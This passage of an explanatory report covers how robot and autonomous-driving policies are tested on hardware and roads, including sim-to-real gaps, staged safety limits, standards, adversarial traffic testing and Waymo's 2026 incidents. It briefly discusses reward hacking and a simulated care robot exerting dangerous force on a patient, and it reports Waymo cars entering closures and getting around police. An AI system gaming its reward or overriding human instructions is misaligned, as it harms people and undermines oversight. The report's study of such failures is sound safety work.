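The physical robot got up in all ten trials without retuning. In three trials, its joints oscillated rapidly once it was up, and the operators intervened for safety. Poddar and colleagues attribute the oscillation to a difference in damping between the simulator and the robot. By the sample-size rule for rare failures, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

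Robots often succeed less on hardware than in simulation, even when no reward function is involved. *HUMANO* (2026) trained robot models on 40 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as picking an apple and pushing a chair. The best model succeeded in 72.5% of simulated attempts and 45% of real ones. It had learned by imitation, so reward hacking can't explain the drop. A similar drop in a reward-trained policy therefore isn't evidence of hacking by itself.

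*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) lists the usual causes of the gap between simulation and hardware as motors that respond differently, communication delays and inaccurately simulated ground contact. *AGILE* (2026) adds policies too aggressive for real motors to follow. Its developers addressed this problem with randomisation and penalties on such motion.

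*HuGo* (2026) used a physical humanoid to test control programs written by a language model, with three programs for each of two tasks and 15 trials per program. The best programs for the two tasks succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of trials, close to their simulated rates, though reporting the best of three favours lucky results. Some of the other programs succeeded less often on the robot than in simulation, which the researchers link mainly to contact and to a lower-level controller that followed small speed commands poorly.

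### Limiting harm during hardware trials

A cautious team increases the robot's freedom in stages:

1. Hang the robot from a frame and check that its joints move in the right directions, with the motors limited to a fraction of their torque.
2. Let it stand and step on the floor with a slack tether that catches it if it falls.
3. Remove the tether in an area without people, and keep the torque limits and an emergency stop.
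4. Introduce pushes, uneven ground and finally people, after measuring the forces the robot can exert.

Training can prepare a policy for these limits. Poddar and colleagues first allowed simulated torques ten times what the motors can produce, which made it easier to discover ways of getting up. They then gradually reduced the limit to the real value. A policy from the early stage would have relied on torques the real motors can't produce.

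The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It requires a risk assessment, an emergency stop and other protective functions, and it covers robots that share a workspace with people. The revision added contact limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which allows about 150 newtons when a robot presses steadily on a person's arm. The simulated care robot pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about 20 times that limit.

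An emergency stop that cuts a humanoid's power makes it fall, so ISO began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

These measures limit the damage a bad policy can do, but they can also hide its faults. A tether that carries some of the robot's weight can make an unstable gait look stable. A torque limit can block a violent movement that the policy commands at every step. Testers should log the policy's commands, the robot's movements and each safety intervention. If the policy keeps commanding blocked movements, they can compare the returns of the blocked and permitted behaviour in simulation to check whether the reward function is at fault.

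### Driving among unfamiliar traffic

Tests of driving software usually begin with a scenario suite, a fixed set of situations such as merges, blocked lanes and pedestrians stepping into the road. In an open-loop test, the software only predicts what to do at each moment of a recording. In a closed-loop simulation, its actions change what happens next, so a small steering error can grow and other cars can react. CARLA, one such simulator, models tyre friction, suspension and sensors such as cameras and lidar, but Delavari and colleagues still list transfer from simulation to real roads among the field's persistent challenges.

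A policy can adapt to the habits of other drivers in its environment, just as it adapts to a physics engine. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, BehaviorBench, to test for this. They picked 1,000 highly interactive situations from recordings of real traffic and changed what controlled the other cars.

The score for a situation is zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise it depends on lane alignment, lane centring and comfort. The table shows average scores out of 100 for a policy trained by self-play, a planner that follows hand-written rules, and a combination of the two.

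| Other cars | Self-play | Rules | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 | 74.0 |
| Simple car-following model | 45.1 | 24.1 | 57.1 |
| Aggressive drivers | 46.5 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| Cautious drivers | 40.1 | 8.4 | 39.1 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 20.7 | 52.4 |

The self-play policy scored best when the other cars were also driven by a self-play policy, and it almost never caused a collision in that traffic. When the simple car-following model controlled the other cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high. The gap remained after 100 billion steps of training, and adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping widened it, so a more detailed reward did not make up for the lack of varied traffic.

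Some of the differences come from the tests themselves. Replayed cars can't brake when the tested car does something new, and cautious drivers can block the road and keep the tested car from its goal. The benchmark also has no traffic lights or stop signs. But the car-following model does react to other vehicles, so the higher collision rate in that test is good evidence that the policy had adapted to the cars it trained with.

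The ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios. On the standard nuPlan test, where most situations are routine, the rule-based planner scored 92 and the self-play policy 67, whereas the self-play policy scored higher on BehaviorBench. The combination of the two follows the rule-based planner unless all of that planner's proposed paths score zero. In that case, it simulates each of the self-play policy's preferred actions for one second and picks the best. Distelzweig and colleagues also regard the random reward weights used in Gigaflow as an effective remedy, though one that requires a lot of computation.

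### Accelerated tests with adversarial traffic

Serious crashes are so rare that most driving is uneventful, even in a good simulator. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when one of the surrounding cars should make a risky move, such as cutting in sharply. These cars drive normally most of the time.

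This network is hard to train because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash, which is also why testing is slow. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

They then corrected for the extra danger with the same kind of reweighting that Uesato and colleagues used for rare falls. A crash counts for less if it follows a move that the test traffic makes more often than real drivers do. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The researchers also ran a physical car on test tracks while feeding its software simulated traffic, so a dangerous cut-in could not injure anyone.

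The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of how often real drivers make each move. If that model leaves out a manoeuvre, the adversarial traffic won't perform it, and reweighting can't account for any crashes it would cause.

### From the test track to driverless service

On a closed track, staff can repeat a hazard with dummies and soft targets, and the car's real brakes, tyres and sensors replace the simulated ones. The car then drives on public roads with a trained driver who can take over. Taking over can prevent harm, but it also hides what the car would have done, so engineers replay each takeover in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not intervened. Driverless service usually starts in a limited area, with restrictions on roads, speeds and weather that the company relaxes as evidence accumulates.

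Rules and standards cover different parts of this process:

- **UN Regulation No. 157** sets approval requirements for automated lane keeping on motorways. It took effect in 2021 with a top speed of 60 kilometres per hour, and later amendments raised this to 130 and allowed lane changes. UN negotiators also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with adoption planned for June 2026. The United States doesn't use UN approvals, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.
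- **ISO 21448**, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. A car that drives badly because its reward favours bad driving would fit this description. The standard asks developers to reduce the known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones.
- **UL 4600**, whose third edition appeared in 2023, asks the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It sets no number of test miles, and it expects the developer to keep checking the argument after release.

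### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, so behaviour that occurs once in a million rides happens about every two weeks. Few test programmes could find such rare behaviour before release, so monitoring the cars in service is part of testing them.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers far more driving than any trial with a few cars could.

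On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

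Waymo said the closure incident caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not have changed the injury-crash rate, and a company that monitored only crashes would have missed it. Logs of closed roads entered, police instructions ignored and remote interventions can reveal such behaviour sooner. They don't show the cause, because an outdated map, a missed traffic cone, a planning error or a badly weighted objective could each send a car into a closed road.
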